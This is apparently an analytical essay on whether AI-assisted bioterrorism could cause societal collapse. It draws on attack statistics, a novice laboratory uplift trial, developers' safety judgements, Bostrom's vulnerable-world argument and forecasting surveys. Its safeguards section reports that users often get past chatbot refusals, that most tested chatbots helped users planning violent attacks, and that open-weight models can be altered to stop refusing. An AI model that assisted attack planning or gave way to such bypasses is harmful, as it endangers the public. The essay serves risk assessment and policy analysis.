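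This is somewhat reassuring about the near future, but analysts have been complacent before. Broekaert and Clarke quote Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, a terrorism researcher who admitted that he and many colleagues had dismissed early concerns about drones. They had imagined terrorists flying large military aircraft, which American air power would easily shoot down, but the Islamic State bought small drones instead. The pattern suggests that terrorists will take up engineered pathogens late, if at all, once somebody else has made the work cheap and reliable. Their current eagerness matters less than how close AI has brought us to that point.

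### How rare very large attacks are

Statistics on past attacks can be used to estimate the danger without judging anyone's motives. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2006, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. The average deadly attack killed about four people, and the worst killed 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001. Above about a dozen deaths, attack sizes follow a power law, which means that each time the number of deaths doubles, the frequency falls by the same factor. Attacks far larger than the average are therefore much more common than they would be if attack sizes clustered around their average, as human heights do.

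The exponent determines how steeply attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises. Clauset and colleagues estimated it at 2.38. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put it at 2.4, give or take 0.1, using 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007. These estimates apply to the chance that an attack kills exactly *x* people. The exponent for the chance that it kills *at least* *x* people is one lower, so that chance is proportional to *x*^−1.4. Attacks that kill at least 10*x* people are therefore about 25 times (10^1.4) rarer than attacks that kill at least *x*.

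On this evidence, 11 September was not a freak event. Clauset and Woodard removed it from the data, fitted several curves to the remaining attacks, and estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. The lowest estimate came from a curve that falls faster than a power law at very large sizes, and the data were too sparse to rule that curve out. They also forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021, assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. No such attack seems to have happened, which is consistent with all of these estimates.

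About 8.3 per cent of the deadly attacks killed ten or more people, so on the same curve the chance that a deadly attack kills at least *x* people is roughly 0.083 × (*x*/10)^−1.4. Extended to a million deaths, the curve gives a chance of about eight in a billion. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, an attack that killed at least a million people would happen about once every 60,000 years on average. An exponent of −1.5 would lengthen that interval to about 190,000 years, and an exponent of −1.3 would shorten it to about 19,000.

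Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a similar calculation, which they call naive, for chemical and biological attacks alone. Clauset and colleagues had estimated an exponent of only 1.5 for these attacks, so the chance that one causes at least *x* casualties is proportional to *x*^−0.5, and attacks at least ten times as large are only about three times rarer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year. The table shows the average wait for an attack of each size under the two sets of assumptions. The number of casualties in the last row is roughly a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament.

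| Deaths, at least | All terrorism, 2,000 deadly attacks a year | Chemical and biological, one attack a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 years | 30 years |
| 1 million | 60,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 800 million | 700 million years | 28,000 years |

The two columns also differ in which attacks would cause most of the deaths. For terrorism in general, attacks ten times as large are 25 times rarer, so they cause only 40 per cent as many deaths in total. For chemical and biological terrorism, attacks ten times as large would cause about three times as many deaths in total, so the largest imaginable attack is the main concern.

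The right-hand column is much weaker than the left. Clauset and colleagues estimated their exponent from just 19 chemical and biological attacks, with a standard error of 0.2. Within that margin, the chance that an attack kills five billion people ranges from about one in 800 to one in six million. Their figures for these weapons combine injuries and deaths, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat them all as deaths. The largest entry is the Tokyo sarin attack. Well over 99 per cent of its casualties survived, and Clauset and colleagues say its recorded size is too high. The assumed rate of one attack a year also includes hoaxes and threats. These problems make the column too pessimistic as a summary of the past.

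Other statisticians have questioned the approach itself. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduced the debate in the journal that published Clauset and Woodard's paper, reports doubts about whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard agree that their assumptions would be foolish over very long periods, so a wait of 60,000 years can't be taken literally. Clauset and Wiegel's *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports that the power law holds within each type of weapon but not within each region or tactic, which makes it harder to believe that one process generates every attack.

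A contagious pathogen would invalidate the extrapolation for a more basic reason. A bomb kills people who are near it, so killing ten times as many usually takes a bigger bomb, a more crowded target or more attackers. With a disease, the toll depends mostly on how many other people each patient infects, so much the same effort by the attackers might cause a small outbreak or a huge one. If each patient infects 0.8 others on average, an outbreak that starts with 100 cases dies out after about 500. If the average is 2, the twentieth round of infection in the same outbreak would add roughly 100 million cases, unless immunity or public health measures had slowed it first.

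Most contagious attacks should therefore die out, while perhaps a tiny share become pandemics, with few outcomes in between. A curve fitted to bombings and shootings can't be used to estimate how often an attack would cause a pandemic. It could greatly underestimate the risk if terrorists could obtain an engineered pathogen, or overestimate it if they never will. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly note that their own models rely on historical data and so leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that puts advanced weapons within many more people's reach.

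### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Several attackers and alleged plotters consulted chatbots in 2025. The Canadian scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage reviewed these cases in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at the US military academy at West Point. In Finland, a 16-year-old suspect allegedly wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing three pupils at a school in May. Later that month a bomb exploded at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and federal investigators said the suspects had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Similar allegations concern the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January and a man arrested on Long Island in June with homemade explosive devices. Byman and Subrahmanian add a bombing in Delhi in November. According to Indian investigators, the main accused had learned about making a rocket from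 YouTube and ChatGPT.

As Veilleux-Lepage says, it is unclear whether AI gave any of these people an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Terrorists made bombs long before chatbots existed, and the Delhi suspect was also watching videos. In the Vienna case that Broekaert and Clarke describe, police arrested an 18-year-old supporter of the Islamic State in April 2025. They found violent fantasies and questions about explosives in his ChatGPT logs, but no imminent plot. A log shows that a suspect asked a chatbot for information, but not whether he could have found it with a search engine. But the published cases may be a poor sample, because police mostly see the people they catch and governments keep many foiled plots secret.

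The AI in these cases helped, if at all, with ordinary violence. Veilleux-Lepage describes an argument that this is the main near-term danger. The argument is that policy debates focus on the most destructive attack AI could make possible, while AI may do more to lower the "capability floor", the minimum competence needed to carry out an effective attack. Byman and Subrahmanian similarly expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent. They point out that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which a chatbot can't do much about.

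A lower floor would mean more victims, but would not by itself make a collapse much more likely. If AI doubled the number of deadly attacks without changing the mix of sizes, the average wait for an attack that killed a million people would fall from 60,000 years to 30,000 on the general curve. If AI instead made the largest attacks relatively more common, so that an attack ten times as deadly were 16 times rarer rather than 25, the wait would fall to about 6,000 years even with no increase in the number of attacks. How much AI raises the chance of an attack that derails AI development depends mainly on whether it helps people do difficult biology.

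### The laboratory trial

Until recently, the evidence on that question came mostly from written tests. A study by the American research organisation RAND compared plans for biological attacks that teams wrote with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference. By 2025, however, the best models were outscoring human experts on tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Neither result shows how well an untrained person could carry out the laboratory work with a model's help.

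Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

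Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

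The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. They therefore pooled the five tasks in a post hoc statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders novices, to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, so AI probably gave some help even where it did not lead to a finished result.

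In the same model, the estimated increase for the three core tasks together was 1.3-fold, about the same as the 1.4-fold increase for a single task. The trial therefore doesn't support multiplying 1.4 by itself for every step of a long project, which would imply that AI helps greatly overall. An increase of that size also matters little when the starting chance is tiny. If a group had one chance in ten thousand of making a working weapon, AI would raise it to about one and a half in ten thousand.

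The participants' experiences suggest why the models helped so little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when working out which pieces of DNA to join, and a novice cannot easily notice such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like when done properly. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence, overestimating both the novices and the models.

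The trial is also the best available test of Kurzweil's claim about college laboratories. More than nine in ten participants in each group failed the core tasks, even though the laboratory was well stocked and the tasks were simpler than the real ones. Hong and colleagues did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. A terrorist would have to do all of this in secret. However, a determined group could recruit people who already had some training and spend years on the project, whereas the participants had eight weeks.

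The trial used older models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, so the more recent evidence consists largely of developers' own assessments. Developers set thresholds of dangerous capability and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have ample resources, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, about seven months after it had first treated a model as "High", the level below.

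These judgements are compatible with the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied novices, whereas Anthropic was worried about groups with money and expertise. Aum had plenty of money and a staff of scientists who lacked particular skills, and a model that can find the fault in a failed experiment might have helped them more than it would a beginner. But companies make these judgements about their own products, mostly from tests on computers, and the trial shows how much such tests can overstate a model's usefulness in the laboratory.

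### Safeguards and their gaps

Kurzweil's rapid-response system would help only after an attack had begun, while model safeguards and DNA screening are meant to prevent one. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, add separate filters that check questions and answers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. They can also restrict their most capable systems to approved users, as OpenAI has done with Astra's full cyber capabilities.

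Determined users often get past such measures. Veilleux-Lepage cites research in which more than half of attempts to make five major AI platforms produce content endorsing violence succeeded. Companies probably restrict detailed help with pathogens more tightly than violent rhetoric, so this figure may overstate how easily users can get the help that matters most here. He also cites a 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten leading chatbots typically helped users who were planning violent attacks.

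Monitoring can produce far more false alarms than real warnings because so few users are plotting attacks. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a filter catches nearly all of these people but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. The company would then have about a thousand false alarms for each real plotter, and someone would have to decide which flagged users to report to the police. Correct warnings also help only if someone acts on them. According to Broekaert and Clarke, OpenAI failed to act appropriately on flagged conversations by the person who carried out a mass school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026.

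None of these measures works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Users can alter them so that they no longer refuse requests, and no company sees the conversation. A user of the Islamic State's chat server recommended them for this reason. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, but that number is a poor measure of the danger, since a model too weak to help with biology is no more useful in thousands of versions. How far the best open models lag behind those of the large companies matters more, and experts disagree about it. Byman and Subrahmanian think the newest are probably not far behind, while Broekaert and Clarke consider locally run models often much less powerful. The gap hardly matters for simple bomb-making. For difficult biology, it may keep the most useful help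 behind a company's safeguards, but only until an open model catches up.

A would-be attacker who got good advice would still need materials. Mail-order DNA companies worried Kurzweil in 2005, but many now compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. The leading companies formed an industry body in 2009 to set common standards. This screening applies whichever chatbot a customer used, if any. The laboratory trial did not include the step where this screening applies, so an attacker would face a barrier that the participants did not.

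Screening is largely voluntary in much of the world, and companies differ in how strictly they do it. Its databases work best for hazards that biologists already know about, but AI tools can now design proteins unlike any in nature. Byman and Subrahmanian warn that these tools have few safeguards. Governments could make screening compulsory and pay for better databases, but a law in one country does not bind suppliers in another.

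## How an attack could lead to societal collapse

An attack that got past those barriers could kill millions of people without stopping AI research. Research would stop only if the survivors could no longer sustain a complex society. It is hard to say how many deaths that would take, because much of the damage would come from people's reactions to the disease.

### Missing workers and linked services

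Power, water and fuel supplies depend on small groups of specialists, such as the controllers who balance an electricity grid. In an epidemic, many of them would be absent at once, some because they had died but more because they were ill, looking after relatives or too frightened to come in. In Philadelphia in October 1918, an influenza epidemic that killed only about 1 per cent of the city's people kept so many telephone operators away that the company asked customers to make only essential calls.

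Staffing can fail quite suddenly as absence rises. A control room might have twelve qualified operators and need at least eight. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being absent on a given day, independently of the others, the room has enough staff on more than 99 per cent of days. At 30 per cent absence it has enough on 72 per cent of days, and at 50 per cent on only 19 per cent. If a city needs three such rooms working together, all three would have enough staff on 38 per cent of days at 30 per cent absence, and on fewer than 1 per cent of days at 50 per cent absence. Managers would lengthen shifts and call back retired staff, which would help, but colleagues also infect one another, so their absences would not be independent.

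These services also depend on each other. Gas-fired power stations burn gas that is pumped and processed largely by equipment that runs on electricity. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, grid operators cut power to some customers to keep the grid from failing. Some of these cuts shut down gas facilities, which left power stations even shorter of fuel. Food supplies have similar weaknesses, since lorries need diesel, filling stations need electricity to pump it, and supermarkets hold only a few days' stock of fresh food.

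Help from outside can end a failure quickly. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, engineers restored most of the supply within a day, partly by drawing electricity from France and Morocco. Access to outside help is the main practical difference between a regional collapse and a global one. After a regional collapse, other countries can send engineers, food and spare parts, but in a global collapse they would all need these things themselves. Other countries could still help after a bombing or an attack on one country's grid. A contagious pathogen might spread to them too, although New Zealand and some other islands kept covid-19 out for long periods by closing their borders.

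### Public order and retaliation

An attack would not necessarily lead to disorder. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that people help their neighbours and that looting is rarer than rumoured. But they have mostly studied storms, floods and earthquakes, where help arrives within days and people don't risk infection by helping each other.

An engineered epidemic would also give people somebody to blame. During the Black Death, Christians in many European towns falsely accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. In Strasbourg in 1349, they burned hundreds alive. After a real attack, people would be right that somebody had caused the disease, but they might still turn on the wrong group.

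Governments could make the same mistake with armies. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria, and by early August most of the great powers of Europe were at war. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the following month India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days. They then agreed to a ceasefire, so such a crisis need not run out of control.

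An engineered pathogen would be harder to trace than gunmen, and several countries would be plausible suspects. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the biological risk experts in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) expected that by 2050 about ten countries would be thought to have active bioweapons programmes. A government whose people were dying might retaliate against the wrong country. If this led to nuclear war, the war would destroy many of the power stations, ports and factories that a disease leaves standing. A pathogen that is not deadly enough to bring down states by itself may therefore be most likely to cause a global collapse by provoking a war.

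### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a general argument that a single invention might devastate civilisation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. Once a ball is drawn, humanity cannot put it back.

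The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated more exactly, it says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in this condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
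- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable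 to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but other physicists would have found it. A government could have closed physics departments, but the students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the answer.

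Attacks would then begin, carried out by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, survivors would flee the cities and give up glass and electricity, while the police searched homes and executed anyone found with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order would break down and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, followed by famine and disease, until nobody could put together a bomb. Survivors would still remember how to make one, so the danger would return as soon as they could produce glass and electric current again.

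To cause societal collapse, nuclear bombs would have to be much easier to make than a deadly pathogen. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. If twenty groups tried and each had a one-in-ten chance, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Nobody knows whether such a pathogen is possible, or whether it could be that easy to make.

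### Bostrom's remedies and their critics

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. He rejects a general halt to technology because it would require inventive activity to stop nearly everywhere and would do so much harm that it could itself count as an existential catastrophe. He favours giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This is close to Kurzweil's combination of faster defences and fine-grained relinquishment.

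Changing people's motives would help little. Bostrom assumes that a dangerous technology is about equally likely to need one willing destroyer, ten, a hundred and so on. If the number needed ranges from one to a million, it spans six factors of ten. Halving the number of willing people removes only 0.3 of a factor of ten, which would prevent about 5 per cent of the disasters. Bostrom puts the benefit at 5 or 10 per cent.

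That leaves preventive policing and stronger global governance. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He imagines stopping them all with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. At $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. AI would interpret the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious, so a society that had given up AI entirely could not run the system.

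Global governance would also be necessary, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could put all the others at risk. Global governance could also prevent wars between states, which domestic surveillance would do little to stop and might make worse. Bostrom would accept several forms of it, including a single dominant superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency.

He admits that despots could misuse mass surveillance, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the result might be irreversible. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he argues that waiting for clear evidence may be unsafe, since the system would take years to build and any warning might come only hours or days in advance. He also suggests more modest measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored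 companies. These seem much easier to defend, though they would protect against only some of the possible black balls.

The economist Robin Hanson questions the premise in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People often warn that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computers, but he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme scenarios leads to bad policy. The record of chemical and biological terrorism since 1995 supports him on the trend. But Bostrom's argument is about a sudden discovery, which past data would not reveal, so Bostrom's hypothesis is hard to test or refute.

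In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing from an urn. He argues that inventors do not draw technologies at random, since each one grows out of others through testing and refinement. He therefore wants researchers to map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. Mapping would help only if governments could then keep people away from the dangerous technologies it revealed, and a published map would also be useful to terrorists.

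Ćirković also warns that totalitarian surveillance could create more people who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo formed in a democracy. Under Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the number of willing destroyers would raise the risk only modestly, so repression would have to multiply that number many times to cancel the benefit of good policing.

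### What happened after past disasters

History gives some idea of how many deaths a society can absorb. The shares below are approximate, and historians still dispute several of them.

| Disaster | Share of people killed |
|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | A third to a half of Europe |
| First World War | About 1 per cent of the world |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 1 to 5 per cent of the world |
| Second World War | 2 to 3 per cent of the world, about 14 per cent of the Soviet Union |
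| Covid-19, 2020–2021 | About 0.2 per cent of the world |

The Black Death killed a far larger share of Europe's population than Bostrom's 15 per cent, yet most European states survived it. In England, manorial courts went on recording who had died and who had taken over their land. Surviving labourers demanded higher pay, and the government tried to hold wages down by law in 1349 and 1351. It also continued its war with France and won the battle of Poitiers in 1356. The institutions did not have to be rebuilt, though the population took well over a century to recover.

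The Soviet case is more relevant to technology. The Soviet Union lost about one person in seven during the Second World War, which is close to Bostrom's threshold, but on a national scale. By the end of 1941 it had moved around 1,500 factories east, away from the German advance, and in 1949, four years after the war ended, it tested an atomic bomb. These losses did not prevent a determined government from pursuing advanced research, though the Soviet Union also had wartime aid from its allies and, as Bostrom notes, spies inside the American bomb project.

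The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, who made up much of the workforce, but armies kept fighting until the armistice in November. In 2020 governments closed much of the economy to control covid-19, but world output fell by only about 3 per cent and passed its earlier level the next year. Electricity and food supplies continued almost everywhere.

The peoples of the Americas fared much worse after 1492. By most estimates their population fell by well over half within about a century, and the Aztec and Inca empires fell. Bostrom calls the inventions that brought Europeans across the ocean a possible black-ball event for the peoples already living there. Smallpox and other new diseases arrived with invaders who exploited the disruption the diseases caused, so historians cannot easily separate the effects of disease from those of conquest. A future epidemic could also do more harm if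 it led to war.

None of these disasters is a close match for an engineered pathogen. An attacker could release one in many cities at once, wait until a country was least prepared, or release a second strain after people had become immune to the first. Covid-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, so most nurses, drivers and engineers were willing to keep working. If it had killed a third of the people it infected, many of these workers would probably have stayed at home.

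Most people in fourteenth-century England lived on the land and ate food grown nearby, so the loss of a distant town did not stop them from eating, whereas city dwellers today depend on strangers for almost everything. But modern countries have vaccines, remote work and machines that let a few farmers feed many people, none of which the survivors of the Black Death had. The historical record makes it doubtful that the death of 10 or 15 per cent of a population would be enough to end organised society. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if electricity failed for months in most countries.

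### Forecasts of engineered pandemics

Since no close precedent exists, researchers have asked people to estimate the danger. The XPT, a forecasting tournament, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. Because the organisers feared that open discussion of the deadliest pathogens could spread dangerous information, they asked about catastrophe and extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for written reasons. Only seven biological risk experts completed the later survey.

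Williams reports the following medians for the chance of each outcome by 2100. A catastrophe still means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1 per cent of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
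| Natural pathogen kills over 1 per cent of humanity | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Dividing these medians suggests, roughly, that the two groups disagree most about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply a chance of about one in five that an engineered epidemic killing over 1 per cent of people becomes a catastrophe, and the experts' imply a little under one in three. But the experts' figures suggest that a third of such catastrophes would end in extinction, against about one in eighty for the superforecasters.

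The experts' answers are not very consistent. They expected 3.4 biological weapons attacks by 2050 that kill over 1,000 people, while the superforecasters expected two. But for attacks that kill over 100,000, the experts' median was zero, while the superforecasters gave small positive numbers. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. The dates also differ, so an expert could expect the worst attacks after 2050. With so few experts, one or two changed answers could move a median a long way.

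### Why specialists and superforecasters disagree

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Part of the gap may come from who took part. The organisers recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, and people who think a danger is small seldom make a career of studying it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. That habit is less useful for an event with no precedent. Specialists can describe how one might happen, but they may overrate a scenario because they know it in detail.

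Participants also disagreed about what the past implies. Several teams thought the historical rate of natural epidemics that kill over 1 per cent of humanity implies a 20 to 24 per cent chance of another by 2100. Most forecasters gave much lower estimates because of modern medicine. Many doubted that anyone would deliberately attack with a weapon that cannot be aimed, while others pointed to groups that want to kill everyone.

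Early results do not show which group to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on these, and that accuracy had no clear relation to a person's views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Underestimating AI progress could also make forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks too low.

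### How AI changes the yearly risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 top forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The organisers had invited about 1,500 experts, so those who answered may have been unusually interested in the danger.

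The median expert thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the yearly risk would be 1.25 per cent. It would fall to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models closed and made their safeguards harder to bypass, and if laws required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If their answers are taken literally, their forecast would then have risen to 1.5 per cent, but a later survey does not support this. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after they learned the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory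 trial. Beforehand, the median forecast for 2028 was only 0.3 per cent, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the new respondents gave the virology test little weight, or perhaps people react more strongly to an imagined capability than to a real one.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. The virologists had made the least accurate predictions about the trial itself. Their median prediction was that 40 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16 per cent, and the actual figure was about 5 per cent. This is a small piece of evidence that specialists overrate how easily others could do their work, which would make them too pessimistic about attacks. Respondents said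 that if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, they would put the yearly risk at 0.7 per cent.

All these yearly figures include accidental releases and cover events far smaller than a collapse. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is about 8,000 times the death toll of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that AI able to help many more science students make viruses might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. It equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If those deaths come from the added half a percentage point, the average epidemic in the model kills about two million people, far fewer than covid-19 did.

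## What a collapse would do to AI development, and whether it would recover

Damage well short of a societal collapse could interrupt AI development, because the most advanced systems depend on a few factories and companies that would be hard to replace. But researchers can keep working for years with the equipment they have, even if no new equipment arrives, and thousands of people and libraries hold copies of what the field has learned. How long any delay lasts depends on which suppliers an attack or war destroys and whether anyone is left who can rebuild them.

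### What frontier AI depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. Training one takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The table shows who supplies the main inputs, with approximate shares.

| Input | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Advanced processor chips | TSMC makes about nine in ten, mostly in Taiwan |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker |
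| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American company Micron |
| Packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan |
| AI data centres | In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of known capacity and China about 15 per cent |
| Electricity | Local grids; data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's supply in 2024 |
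| Capital | A handful of large American companies, then Chinese companies and several governments |
| Specialists | A few thousand leading researchers, mostly in the United States, China and Britain |

Nvidia designs most AI chips but has no factories of its own. TSMC prints the circuits with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which each have around 100,000 parts. The mirrors and lasers come from Germany and the light sources from California, and ASML's engineers help maintain the machines in customers' factories. If trade between these places stopped, an undamaged factory in Taiwan could run only until it needed a part that nobody nearby could make.

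Some of the other inputs are easier to replace. Researchers can move, and a developer that loses its electricity supply in one country can often buy power in another. Investors could withdraw their money faster than an enemy could destroy a factory, but they could also bring it back quickly.

### Loss of one data-centre region

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone came down near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that, according to the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

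AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites that back one another up after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at the same time, so the standard backup plans failed. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking and payments.

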